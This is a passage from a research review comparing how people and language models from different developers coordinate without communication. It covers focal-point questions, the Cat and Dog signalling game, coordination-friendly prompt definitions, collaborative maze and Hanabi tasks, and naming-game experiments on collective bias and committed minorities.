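| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models agree mostly because similar models already give similar answers, not because they try to coordinate. When people tried to coordinate instead of picking freely, their score rose by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham. The same change raised the Llama models' score by 0.22 and 0.29, and the Qwen models' by 0.15 in both cities. People who pick freely give different answers because their tastes differ, while similar models match without considering their partner, as copies of Qwen2.5-7B did in the ten-player stag hunt.

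Some of the remaining agreement may come from the order of the options. Aharon and colleagues found that models often took the first option on the list, reasoning that another model would do the same. This works only if both see the options in the same order. If a model always took the first of five options, and each of the three orders started with a different one, its 90 answers would split 30-30-30, giving a normalised index of 1.63. If the options were reshuffled for every run, the index would fall to about 1. Scores near 2 are therefore weaker evidence of coordination than they seem, at least for questions where models rely on position.

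### Where the models lost

The largest gaps between people and models in Nottingham came from three questions. When asked for a time of the week, people trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. On the question about Florida and Ontario, people mostly chose Florida, while the models usually chose whichever came first. The last question offered a choice between winning champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy. People chose money and scored 4.33 when coordinating. The models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly less than the 2.8 they had scored when picking without trying to match.

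Models and people also chose differently when the options were the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People guessing a partner's choice mostly said 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number on the list. That rule singles out one answer, and two mathematicians might rely on it, but few people would expect a stranger to use it.

Aharon and colleagues ran the two GPT-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort and found that more reasoning did not clearly improve results and sometimes made them worse. The larger model's reasoning often grew more elaborate but still ended with the first option. When the prompt placed the players in Nottingham, it often chose 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the English football league, and it chose red from a list of colours because the club plays in red. Coordination needs a fact that the partner will also think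 of, and longer reasoning produces more candidates without settling which is obvious.

The team also had GPT-5.2 sort the answers by what makes them stand out. An option can stand out as the only one with some property, the only one without it, the middle of a range or an extreme. In Amsterdam, people asked to coordinate shifted toward the one option that lacked a property the others shared, as team reasoning would suggest. People in Nottingham drew on most of these kinds of feature, while GPT-oss-120B concentrated on central options. This comparison covers only one model's choices and relies on another model's sorting, so it is weak evidence about language models in general.

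### What shared training text supplies

Models from different developers seem to learn what stands out to people from the public text they share. When a prompt told models that they and their partner were people from Nottingham and should choose accordingly, nearly all of them chose Saturday night on the time-of-week question, and their score rose to 4.74. The models had already learned that Saturday night stands out to people, but they hadn't treated it as the answer without this prompt.

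This "culture" prompt was the only one of three that helped consistently. On the Amsterdam questions, coordination scores rose from 1.92 to 2.80 for the Qwen models and from 2.24 to 2.59 for the Llama models. The gains were smaller on the Nottingham questions, from 2.14 to 2.31 for Qwen and from 2.50 to 2.66 for Llama. Culture may not account for all of the improvement, because the prompt also changed the partner from a language model to a human. A prompt that changed only the partner would separate these effects.

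A high index within a group also doesn't mean that its members will match anyone outside it. Aharon and colleagues told models to choose the option most different from the others. On the question about places, nearly all the models then chose Ontario and scored 2.86, almost the same as the 2.88 people scored with Florida. On the question about prizes, the same instruction led more models to choose "win nothing", which raised their score but moved their most common answer even further from people's. This is another example of the gap between self-play and cross-play, with people as the outside partners.

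Aharon and colleagues mixed answers from people with answers from GPT-oss-120B. With the plain prompt, the mixed group scored 0.87 less than people alone on the Nottingham coordination questions. If half of the answers came from the model, then a quarter of random pairs were two people, a quarter were two model answers, and half were one of each. Even if the model's answers matched each other only at the chance rate, the person-model pairs must have scored about 1, which is the chance level. This comparison is a little unfair because the plain prompt gave the model no reason to try to match people's answers. The culture prompt did give it a reason, but the mixed group still scored 0.49 less than people alone in Nottingham and 0.09 less in Amsterdam.

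Differences in language could lead models to different choices in the same way. Isoni and colleagues' review suggests that people may choose heads over tails because English speakers say "heads and tails" in that order. The French phrase *pile ou face* puts tails first, so an agent working in French could have an equally natural reason to pick tails, even if it learned from the same bilingual text as its partner. Aharon and colleagues' prompts are in English, so their results don't show how often this happens.

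### When the payoffs differ

All of these questions pay both players the same amount for a match, whichever option they match on. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) tested unequal payoffs. Two players each chose X or Y and earned money only if they matched. When any match paid each player $5, 76% chose X, enough for two random players to match 64% of the time. When the researchers raised one player's payoff to $5.10 for matching on X and the other's to $5.10 for matching on Y, the expected matching rate fell to 38%, below the 50% expected if both players chose by tossing a coin.

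A rate that low requires players to mismatch systematically. Working back from the averages, only about 27% of the players whom X favoured chose it, compared with about 77% of the others. Most players chose the option that gave the other player the extra ten cents. When the higher payoff was $6 or $10, most players in each role chose the option that favoured themselves, but they still often mismatched, with coordination rates of 46% and 47%.

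Crawford and colleagues explain both patterns by level-k reasoning. In its simplest form, a level-0 player chooses the option with the higher payoff for itself, a level-1 player expects this and gives way, and a level-2 player expects its partner to give way and so chooses the higher payoff. Two players who stop at the same level will always fail to coordinate. This is a problem for copies of one model, which have no obvious reason to stop at different levels.

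In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found some sign of this difficulty. They had thirteen models play single-round games without messages, telling each that the other player was running the same model. On their scale, 1 is the best joint outcome, 0 is the worst equilibrium in which both players follow the same strategy, and −1 is the worst joint outcome. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four of the seven types of game, but between 0.47 and 0.60 in the other three, including the one where players want to match but prefer different equilibria. A small open model, Gemma 4 e4B, scored −0.88 in that game. Several other open models scored below −0.5 when the players had to choose different actions, where it hurts both players to reason alike.

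Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven types of game, so copies of one model can sometimes coordinate. In an example from Sinishaw and colleagues, both agents choose A and earn 3 and 2, while each would earn 1.2 on average if they mixed their choices independently. Both principals gain, but the one whose agent has the second role gets less solely because of that label. Player labels can strongly affect people too. The review by Isoni and colleagues describes a 1993 experiment by Cooper and co-authors in which players reached one player's preferred equilibrium 19% of the time, but 62% of the time when that player moved first, even though the other player couldn't see the move.

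### Claims on a table

Crawford and colleagues' participants chose between two descriptions of who gets what, which draws attention to the conflict. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013), in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, thought that focal points might work better in a more natural setting. Two players separately claimed discs worth money on a grid. If both claimed the same disc, neither got anything. In some games each disc lay nearer one player's base, and in others position gave no such hint. The table shows players' expected earnings as a share of the money available in the two-disc games.

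| Values of the two discs | No disc nearer either player | One disc nearer each player |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 46.7% | 84.4% |
| 6 and 5 | 48.6% | 64.8% |
| 8 and 3 | 45.7% | 51.4% |
| 10 and 1 | 35.0% | 36.9% |

So a label can still help people coordinate when the payoff difference is much larger than ten cents in five dollars, if the setting makes the label natural to follow. But Crawford and colleagues were right that conflict weakens the label's effect, which was no longer statistically significant when the payoffs were 10 and 1. A later experiment separated conflict from inequality with a game in which one player earned more than the other in *both* equilibria. Without a conflict over where to meet, people coordinated more often than in the games with conflict, even when the payoffs were as unequal as 17 and 4.

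Culture also affects which cue people follow. In a 2014 experiment by Jackson and Xing, players could coordinate on either of two unequal splits or on an equal split that paid less in total. When the experimenters made one of the unequal splits stand out, participants from India were more likely than Americans to choose it. Americans responded more when the equal split stood out.

Some people hold back when a cue favours them. In an early experiment by Mehta and colleagues, two players divided £10 that they could earn only by pooling four aces. A player who held one ace asked for £2.50 in 33% of cases, but a player who held three asked for £7.50 in only 12%. In *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games*, Isoni and Sugden (2025) also found that players sometimes declined an advantage that position gave them, although most of the evidence fitted team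 reasoning. A model that took every such advantage would therefore imitate people poorly, though it might be profitable for its principal.

### People and models at the Bargaining Table

Mizrahi, Zuckerman and Laufer (2020), in *Using a Stochastic Agent Model to Optimize Performance*, used a related game, the Bargaining Table, in which disagreement is cheaper. Each player assigns every disc to one of the two players. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of it. For a disc worth 5, the payoffs are:

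| | B assigns it to A | B assigns it to B |
|---|---|---|
| A assigns it to A | 5, 0 | −1, −1 |
| A assigns it to B | −1, −1 | 0, 5 |

Let $q$ be the chance that B concedes the disc to A. Claiming it earns A $5q - (1-q)$ on average, and conceding it earns $-q$, so A should claim it whenever $q$ is above 1/7. The focal rule is to give each disc to the nearer player. If both players follow it on all ten of Mizrahi and colleagues' boards, each earns 52 points.

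Aharon and colleagues combined GPT-oss's assignments with those recorded from 93 university students. The table shows average totals over the ten boards with different players in the first position and a person in the second.

| First player | First player earns | Person in second position earns |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 23.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-oss | 29.1 | 31.7 |
| A program that follows the focal rule | 31.7 | 33.9 |
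| A program that claims every disc | 37.5 | −11.1 |

Both sides earned more when GPT-oss replaced the first person. But the program that claimed every disc earned the most for its own side, because the students often conceded the discs nearer the other player. Two such programs playing each other would each lose 20.8 points. The students had already made their choices and couldn't respond to the program, so it would probably earn less against people who had learned what to expect.

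Making the model larger mainly benefited the human player, who averaged 18.8 points with GPT-oss-20B and 32.0 with GPT-oss-120B. Each model earned about 28.5 for itself. Greater reasoning effort again made no clear difference. The larger model's average fell to 27.3 when Aharon and colleagues told it to maximise its own payoff, and rose to 29.1 when they told it to maximise the two players' joint total.

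## Language models from different developers in the Cat and Dog game

Hayler and colleagues gave language models from several developers the Cat and Dog game, the small lamp-and-wall game that illustrated off-belief learning. Players lose nothing by trying to match in Schelling's questions, but this game penalizes a failed attempt and offers a safe alternative.

Alice sees a cat or a dog, with equal probability, and Bob tries to name it. They share a gain of 10 points if he is right and a loss of 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with the lamp without losing points, give up 5 points to remove the wall, or stop and earn 1 point. Bob can decline to guess and earn 0.5 points.

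| | Bob takes "on" to mean cat | Bob takes "on" to mean dog |
|---|---|---|
| Alice uses "on" for cat | 10 | −10 |
| Alice uses "on" for dog | −10 | 10 |
| Alice removes the wall | 5 | 5 |

Let $q$ be the probability that Bob reads the lamp as Alice means it. If Bob always guesses, signalling earns $10q - 10(1-q) = 20q - 10$ on average, which beats the guaranteed 5 only if $q > 3/4$. With no shared convention, $q$ is ½ and signalling earns 0 on average.

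Bob needs much less confidence to guess than Alice needs to leave the wall standing. Once she has left it standing, guessing is better for him than declining if he is more than 52.5% sure what the lamp means. A sensible Bob will therefore often take a gamble that Alice should not have offered him. Alice can prevent this by herself, because removing the wall earns 5 whichever convention Bob follows.

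A majority convention among language models would help only if the majority were large. Suppose a fraction $f$ of models use "on" for cat. An Alice who knows this can profitably signal if $f$ exceeds 75%. If she instead follows her own habit, which is also "on" for cat with probability $f$, the chance of a match is $f^2 + (1-f)^2$, and $f$ must exceed about 85% for signaling to be profitable.

### Agents that choose one move at a time

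Hayler and colleagues tested two kinds of agent, neither of which practises the game. A text agent reads a description of the game, its own role and what has happened so far, and replies with a move. A code agent reads only the description and writes a program that plays both roles without further help from the model.

Text agents from different developers scored well below 5 together. In one pairing, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and wrote in its reasoning that either convention would be arbitrary and that removing the wall was very safe. It then chose "on" to mean cat, which it described as the usual reading. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took "on" to mean dog, which it called the natural convention, and did not consider declining to guess.

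A later round of games used Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2. The published scores for the twelve mixed pairings average about 2.9 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned exactly 5 points as Alice in every game, so it must have removed the wall each time, although its predecessor had always signalled. When another model played Alice, the mixed pairings averaged 2.2 points. Each pairing played only five games, so the individual scores are very rough.

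Many models had no convention. Hayler and colleagues gave each model the same situation 100 times and found that Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, as Alice, switched the lamp on for both animals. This tells Bob nothing about which animal Alice saw, so if he guesses, he will be right half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 when it played with itself. Alice plausibly uses the same signal for both animals because she sees only one per game, and the model treats "on" as the natural signal for whichever animal it is shown.

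Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe policy. As Alice they removed the wall, and as Bob they declined to guess when the lamp was their only evidence. Qwen3-Max-Thinking did significantly worse, although it is from the same family as Qwen3-14B and has about a trillion parameters.

The team then told each model that its partner was an identical instance of itself, and play got worse. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%, and switched the lamp on for both animals instead. When they saw a dog, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed the wall about half the time, down from over 95%. Having an identical partner should help a model with a consistent idea of the natural convention, since $q$ would be close to 1 and the pair could earn 10. These models became more confident that they shared a convention with their partner, but they were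 no more likely to share one.

### Newer models and longer reasoning

Longer reasoning did not help the smaller models. GPT-5 mini's average fell from 3.23 at low reasoning effort to 0.97 at medium and 0.86 at high. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 1.20, −0.75 and 0.41, differences that could be due to chance. Hayler and colleagues found that with more reasoning, these models more often imagined a shared convention and assumed their partner would adopt it too.

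Three newer models moved the other way. The table gives how often each removed the wall as Alice.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More effort clearly helped Claude Opus 5, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. General ability therefore poorly predicts how a model will treat a stranger. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (2025), which tests models on a game of coded word hints, similarly reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1, then among the most capable reasoning models, were significantly worse than older models at some tasks that involve reasoning about others' beliefs.

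### Agents that write programs

A code agent writes both roles at once, so its Alice and Bob always share a convention, and nearly every program earned close to 10 when paired with itself. The other columns of the table show the results of pairing one program's Alice with another program's Bob.

| Model that wrote the program | With itself | With another program by the same model | With programs by other models |
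|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Average | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |

About 51% of the games between different models' programs ended with a score of zero or less, so two developers' programs agreed about as often as two coin tosses would. The middle column covers only three pairs of programs per model. Even so, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each seem to coordinate reliably with themselves but favor different choices, so a developer who tested either model only against itself would have found almost nothing wrong.

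Many of the programs tried to find a convention by putting things in order, but they used different sensible rules that gave opposite answers. Some put cat before dog and "on" before "off", so that "on" meant cat. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, so that "off" meant cat. Strict alphabetical order also puts "off" first.

The models also assigned roles differently. In another game, two players swap ends of a tunnel with a narrow spot that holds one person. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a program in which the player heading right gives way, while GPT-5.2 wrote one in which that player goes first. Pairs of programs by different models averaged −21.8 in this game, compared with −11.5 for programs paired with themselves.

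Clashing conventions did not cause all of the low scores. In a game where a bridge collapses if both players stay on it too long, programs written by Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 62% of games when paired with themselves, and those written by DeepSeek V3.2 failed in 58%.

Similarity can even lower players' scores. In a ten-round lever game where each player sees the levers under different numbers, players who pull different levers have to decide who moves. If both move to the lever the other just pulled, they swap places and fail to match again. Claude Opus 4.5's programs averaged 2.3 points out of 10 when paired with themselves and 6.2 when paired with other models' programs.

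### When wording helps and when it hurts

Language models can use the labels that other-play scrambles, and sometimes this is enough for them to settle on the same equilibrium. In Tiny Hanabi, each of two players holds card 1 or card 2. The first player chooses A, B or C, and the second sees that choice before choosing from the same three options. If both choose B, they earn 8 whatever the cards are. The first player can instead use A and C to signal which card they hold, which can earn the pair 10.

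Hayler and colleagues altered the game so that either code works, A for 1 and C for 2 or the reverse. A player who can't use the labels should take the sure 8, because a code earns either 10 or nothing and has to succeed more than 80% of the time to do better. But the models mostly settled on A for 1 and C for 2, because it keeps both the letters and the numbers in their usual order. Programs written by different models averaged 9.53 when paired.

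In the original game the payoffs are slightly different, and only the reverse code, A for card 2 and C for card 1, always earns 10, so a player who works through the payoffs has no arbitrary choice to make. Yet the average payoff between different models fell to 6.48, well below the guaranteed 8, and 31% of games earned nothing. GPT-5.2 wrote a program that used the best code, while Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the usual order, with A for card 1, as more natural.

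A lever game shows the competition more directly. One lever has the highest payoff, 1.01, and another has a big red arrow pointing at it. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six of its programs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one with the highest payoff. Either rule would work if everyone used it. Unlike the players in the original lever game, these models fail to coordinate because they have too many good ways to single out a lever.

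Alphabetical order also depends on the language. In English, cat comes before dog, but in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat). Two agents that both match the first animal with the first signal would therefore reach opposite conventions if one read the game in English and the other in German, and the order of the signals stayed the same. This could easily happen to agents that use the same website in different languages.

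Changing the wording also affected how text agents played, even though the payoffs stayed the same. When a red and a blue light replaced "on" and "off", GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B removed it less often and ended the game for 1 point more often. A German translation strengthened that tendency in Qwen3-14B.

Text agents did best when the wording had a meaning that people would also use. In the Hint-Guess game, one player shows a card from their own hand to indicate a card in the partner's hand. Text agents from different developers usually chose the hint that people would choose, such as an identical card, and did about as well together as people do. In one of their odd failures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a card identical to the target, but Grok 4.1 Fast picked a different card because it was matching positions in two sorted lists. Code agents relied on such schemes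 much more and did poorly.

Hayler and colleagues conclude that text agents reason more robustly than code agents, but their results don't support this in every game. In the altered Tiny Hanabi, text agents averaged 7.8 or 7.9 when paired with copies of themselves, less than code agents scored with unfamiliar partners.

### Coordination-friendly definitions

Hu and colleagues asked what learning rule separate designers should agree on before their agents meet in unknown games. Hayler and colleagues propose an equivalent for language models called a coordination-friendly definition, which is a short text of general principles that every developer adds to its agent's instructions.

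The handwritten definition rules out any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. The agent checks whether it could replace its signal with a different, equivalent one, and whether two players in the same position could swap roles. In Cat and Dog, the lamp fails the first test, so Alice removes the wall. With the definition in the prompt, all sixteen pairings of the four models in the later round of games earned 5. Worked examples of good coordination in three other games were less reliable. Mixed pairings given those examples averaged 4.8 by the published scores, but some pairings lost points.

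For code agents, the definition raised the average payoff between different models in Cat and Dog from −0.51 to 4.46. It helped them little in the other games, except the one with the arrow, where they now consistently chose the lever with the highest payoff.

The team also tried the definition on text agents in nine games, with each model playing against a copy of itself. It lowered the rate of serious failures in six games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. These counts overstate the benefit, because two of the improvements for each model come from ten-round versions of Cat and Dog, where a sure total of 50 does not count as a failure. In the simpler version, both models took the sure 5 in every round with the definition and finished with 50, down from averages of 95.8 for Grok 4.1 Fast and 82.7 for GPT-5.2 without it.

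This is too cautious, because players in a repeated game can build a convention from experience. Bob can decline to guess in the first round for a payoff of 0.5, see the right answer, and so learn what Alice's signal means. Nine correct guesses then bring the total to 90.5. Gemini 3 Pro's programs did this in the harder of the two versions. The 3/4 threshold applies to a game played once, and players who use it in a repeated game lose most of the benefit of playing again.

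The definition can also discourage a convention that already works. In the altered Tiny Hanabi, the average score between different models' programs fell from 9.53 to 7.10, below the guaranteed 8. In the bridge game, Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate rose from 14% to 30% because each copy waited for the other to go first. Hayler and colleagues still prefer too much caution to the catastrophic failures of arbitrary conventions. That seems right for strangers who meet once and have a safe option, but the tunnel and the bridge can't be crossed efficiently unless somebody goes first.

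In a search for a better text, GPT-5.4 proposed changes over 20 rounds. Grok 4.1 Fast wrote programs for Cat and Dog and the bridge game, a critic revised them to fit each candidate text, and the search kept the texts that led to the best cross-play. The winning text is one sentence, about a third as long as the original. It tells an agent to choose actions that make sense under several plausible readings by the partner, and to avoid those that depend on the partner guessing one unstated reason.

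This comes close to the calculation with $q$, since it is about how an action would do across partners instead of whether a convention is arbitrary. It improved Grok 4.1 Fast's play as a text agent more than the handwritten version did. The gains were modest between programs written by different models. When the team tried other models, they saw no gains between programs written by the same model. A search over two games may be too narrow to find a general principle.

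### Mixed teams in longer tasks

Neither definition raised scores in a small version of Hanabi with nine cards to play and a single life. A reinforcement learner trained with a large bonus for unpredictability averages 7.7 points in this version, and the text agents fell well short of that. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro gave the hint "1" to point out a new, playable card, but the hint also covered an old card that was now useless. GPT-5.2 played the old card, on the assumption that a partner would hint only at useful cards, and lost the life and the game.

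Mixed teams look much better in results from full-size Hanabi. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models, the best of which averaged about 15 points out of 25. Teams of only Grok-3-mini agents averaged 14.9, and teams of only o4-mini agents averaged 11.3. Teams of o4-mini agents with one Grok-3-mini agent scored between the two, whereas the scores of self-play agents collapse in mixed teams.

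Part of the difference comes from the scoring. Ramesh and colleagues let a team keep its points after it loses its last life, so the same clash lowers the score much less than in Hayler and colleagues' study, where the team gets zero. The language models were also far from expert, and a stronger player can raise a weak team's score even if some hints go wrong. The result is preliminary because it comes from only one pair of models.

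*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi et al., 2026) separated these two effects. Its agents explore, craft and fight in a survival world where some tasks need several agents to act together or hand work over. In initial tests, mixed teams earned more reward than same-model teams on ordinary tasks but less on tasks that required coordination. A combined score could have hidden the lower coordination reward. Among same-model teams on the hardest setting, GPT-5.4 earned 11.8% of the available reward for ordinary tasks and 4.2% for coordination, while Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 13.8% and 17.5%.

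Agents in these longer tasks can often talk, so they could agree on a convention. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested how well they do this by giving two agents the same maze with different halves of the map hidden and requiring both to agree on every move. Most of the 32 models did markedly worse with a copy of themselves than when one agent held both halves. Two copies of Grok-3, for instance, disagreed about coordinates because one wrote the row first and the other read the column first. Neither noticed the mismatch at once because the start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) look the same either way.

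When the agents ran on different models, the first speaker largely set the convention, which helped if that convention was clear. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1-mini covered an average of 77% of the distance to the goal when o3 opened the conversation, and 62% when GPT-4.1-mini did. o3 usually began by spelling out a coordinate system, but when it spoke second it partly imitated its partner's vaguer style. A single opening message from o3 also helped two weaker agents substantially.

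In the mazes, copies had about 40% lower odds of having a dispute than mixed pairs. When copies did disagree, they were about as likely as mixed pairs to argue over strategy or the meaning of terms.

Agents can also send too little information about how sure they are. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026), agents in the same maze task exchanged either a proposed move or a probability for each move. A proposed move is the same message whether the sender is 51% or 99% sure. The probabilities the models stated were often no better, because they were biased. Performance improved consistently once the researchers corrected the probabilities to match how often each move was right. Cat and Dog has a similar weakness, since an Alice who signals to a stranger acts as if she were more than 75% sure of being understood.

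Coding agents also do worse in pairs than alone, even when they can talk to each other. *CooperBench* (2026) gives two agents separate features to add to the same project, and the features may conflict. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time in pairs, a rate around 50% lower than when one agent built both features.

But two different models can do better together than two copies of either one. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, had pairs of models share a limited pool of resources after exchanging up to five messages each. If they asked for more than the pool held, both got nothing. When the two agents' goals were fully compatible, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini together earned 97.9% of the best possible total, compared with 91.1% for two copies of Sonnet and 94.0% for two copies of GPT-5 Mini. Mixed pairs that included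 the weaker Qwen 3.5 Flash scored between the same-model pairs of their two members. Same-model pairs averaged 87.2% in these compatible games with messages and 56.8% without them.

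## How populations of agents settle on a name

Two agents that keep meeting can build a convention from experience, as Gemini 3 Pro's programs did in the repeated Cat and Dog game. This is harder in a population, because different pairs may settle on different conventions. Researchers study the problem with the naming game, in which agents meet in random pairs and try to use the same name for something.

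*Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) describes the classical Naming Game, in which each agent keeps a list of the words it knows. A speaker says a word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the listener knows the word, both agents delete all their other words. If not, the listener adds the word to its list. The lists grow at first, then increasingly overlap, and finally shrink to a single word that every agent uses.

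Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play the game. A program picks two of 24 agents at random, and each chooses from the same ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt lists both players' choices and the payoffs from its last five interactions. The program shuffles the order of the letters every time, so agents can't coordinate by taking the first one.

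The prompt describes a game between two players and never mentions a population, so agents have no reason to aim for general agreement. They also never see how common each letter is, and they have no safe option. Two agents choosing at random among ten letters lose 35 points each on average, and an agent can do better only by predicting its partner's letter.

The team tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, each with about 70 billion parameters, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each population consisted of copies of one model. With all four models, the agents in a population came to agree on a single letter, and with all but Llama 2 they did so by about round 15. A round is as many pairings as there are agents. Populations of up to 200 Llama 3 agents needed a similar number of rounds.

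### How an even start produces a lopsided result

When Llama 3 agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, they consistently settled on A, which is unsurprising because single agents strongly favoured A from the start. To rule out agreement due to a shared preference, Flint Ashery and colleagues offered only Q and M, which agents with no memory chose about equally often. They then ran 40 populations of each model.

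| Model | First choices that were M | Populations that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

This is collective bias, a preference that appears in the population's choice even though individual agents show none at the start. The evidence is very strong for the Llama models but weak for Claude, because 40 fair coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven as its 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. The bias also depends on the names. Llama 3 always chose X over Y, but F over J in only 24 of 40 runs, which could easily be chance.

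The bias comes from how agents respond to their memories. Llama 3.1 agents that matched in their first interaction and failed to match in their second switched from Q to M 93.6% of the time, but from M to Q only 84.1% of the time. Every mismatch involves one agent that said Q and one that said M. If all agents responded this way, 93.6% of those that said Q and 15.9% of those that said M would say M next, or about 55% of mismatched agents overall.

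Now let $x$ be the share of a large population that says M. Suppose everyone plays once per round and repeats the same letter after a match. A share $x^2$ of the agents match on M, and a share $2x(1-x)$ are in mismatched pairs. The share saying M in the next round is therefore

$$x' = x^2 + 0.55 \cdot 2x(1-x) = x + 0.1\,x(1-x)$$

M's share rises from 50% to 73% after 10 rounds, 89% after 20 and 96% after 30. If mismatched agents were equally likely to say either letter next, the share would stay at 50%.

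Real agents have longer memories, and some histories produce a much stronger preference. An agent that had said M to a partner's Q, then Q to a partner's M, chose M 84.8% of the time. With the letters reversed, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. The preference can also change direction. Llama 3.1's second choices slightly favoured Q, so anyone extrapolating from them would have predicted the wrong winner.

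Training a model to be an assistant doesn't seem to be the source of the bias. Flint Ashery and colleagues repeated the test on the version of Llama 3.1 trained only to predict text, using two random strings as names. It chose one string 50.6% of the time at first, and 63.0% when it had one interaction in memory.

### Overturning a settled name

Once a population has settled on a name, an agent that switches to another name alone will fail to match its partners. In the stag hunt models, rare random mistakes could eventually move a population to another equilibrium. A committed minority can also do this by always using a different name, whatever its partners say. The critical mass is the smallest share of committed agents that makes the rest switch. Earlier theoretical models put it between 10% and 40%, and an experiment with people found about 25%.

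Flint Ashery and colleagues started each population in full agreement on one letter and added agents committed to the other.

| Model | Committed agents needed to replace M | Committed agents needed to replace Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 12.5% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 42% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | 67% | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 21% |

The letter that usually wins from an even start is also harder to dislodge, except for Claude, which had the weakest bias. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents. The models aren't strictly comparable, because the Llama 3 figures come from only three runs per condition, with 48 agents that remembered three interactions instead of five. For the other models, a takeover had to happen within 30 rounds, so a smaller committed group might have succeeded with more time.

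The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention, called the critical mass, depends on which name would replace it. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) measured the critical mass for every pair in a set of eight names. In populations of a DeepSeek model, 3% of agents could move the others from one particular name to another, while the reverse change took more than 63%. An attacker who could not establish a name directly could sometimes do so by first moving the population to a third name. However, fewer than 10% of the routes through one intermediate name required fewer committed agents in total than the direct change.

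### Did the models already know the answer?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models may only be reproducing published research. The naming game is well known, so the models' training text probably includes descriptions of it and its results. Barrie and Törnberg gave 14 models the game's rules and asked what the set-up resembled, what to do after a match and how the game would end. Most models identified it as a coordination game and said to repeat a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted that everyone would converge on one option.

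They also argued that the program itself made agreement trivial, because agents discard all other names after a match, as in the classical game.

*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) defends the discarding rule as a standard part of the game and points out that it treats all names alike, so it can't explain why one name keeps winning. Later work from the same group further weakens the objection. In its formal description of the game, an agent forgets only its oldest interaction, whether or not it has just matched, and populations still converge.

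In their reply on training data, Flint Ashery and colleagues used the critics' own test as evidence against them. The models' answers in that test described two players who find a match and stick to it. When Flint Ashery and colleagues asked directly, every model they tested said it was facing one partner, not a population. If agents kept the first successful name, as those answers advised, different pairs would settle on different names and the population would never agree.

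The reply also cited results that memorising the outcome would not produce. Committed minorities overturned settled names, Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q unprompted, and the strength of the bias differed between models. This is a good answer to the claim that models recite a known outcome, because no published experiment gives a reason to expect M to beat Q. But it doesn't show that the models worked out for themselves how to respond to a partner. They may well have learned that from text. Barrie and Törnberg cite a similar case, an experiment in which economics students reached equilibrium more often than other people.

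A simpler shortcut, choosing the first name in a list, can also look like an emerging convention. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), six models reached agreement at the earliest point the test could detect. For the five whose full records survived, all of the first twenty pairings matched on the first name in the list. That name was a focal point, so the agents didn't need to build a convention. Flint Ashery and colleagues' agents couldn't use this shortcut because the program shuffled their lists.

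### Larger groups

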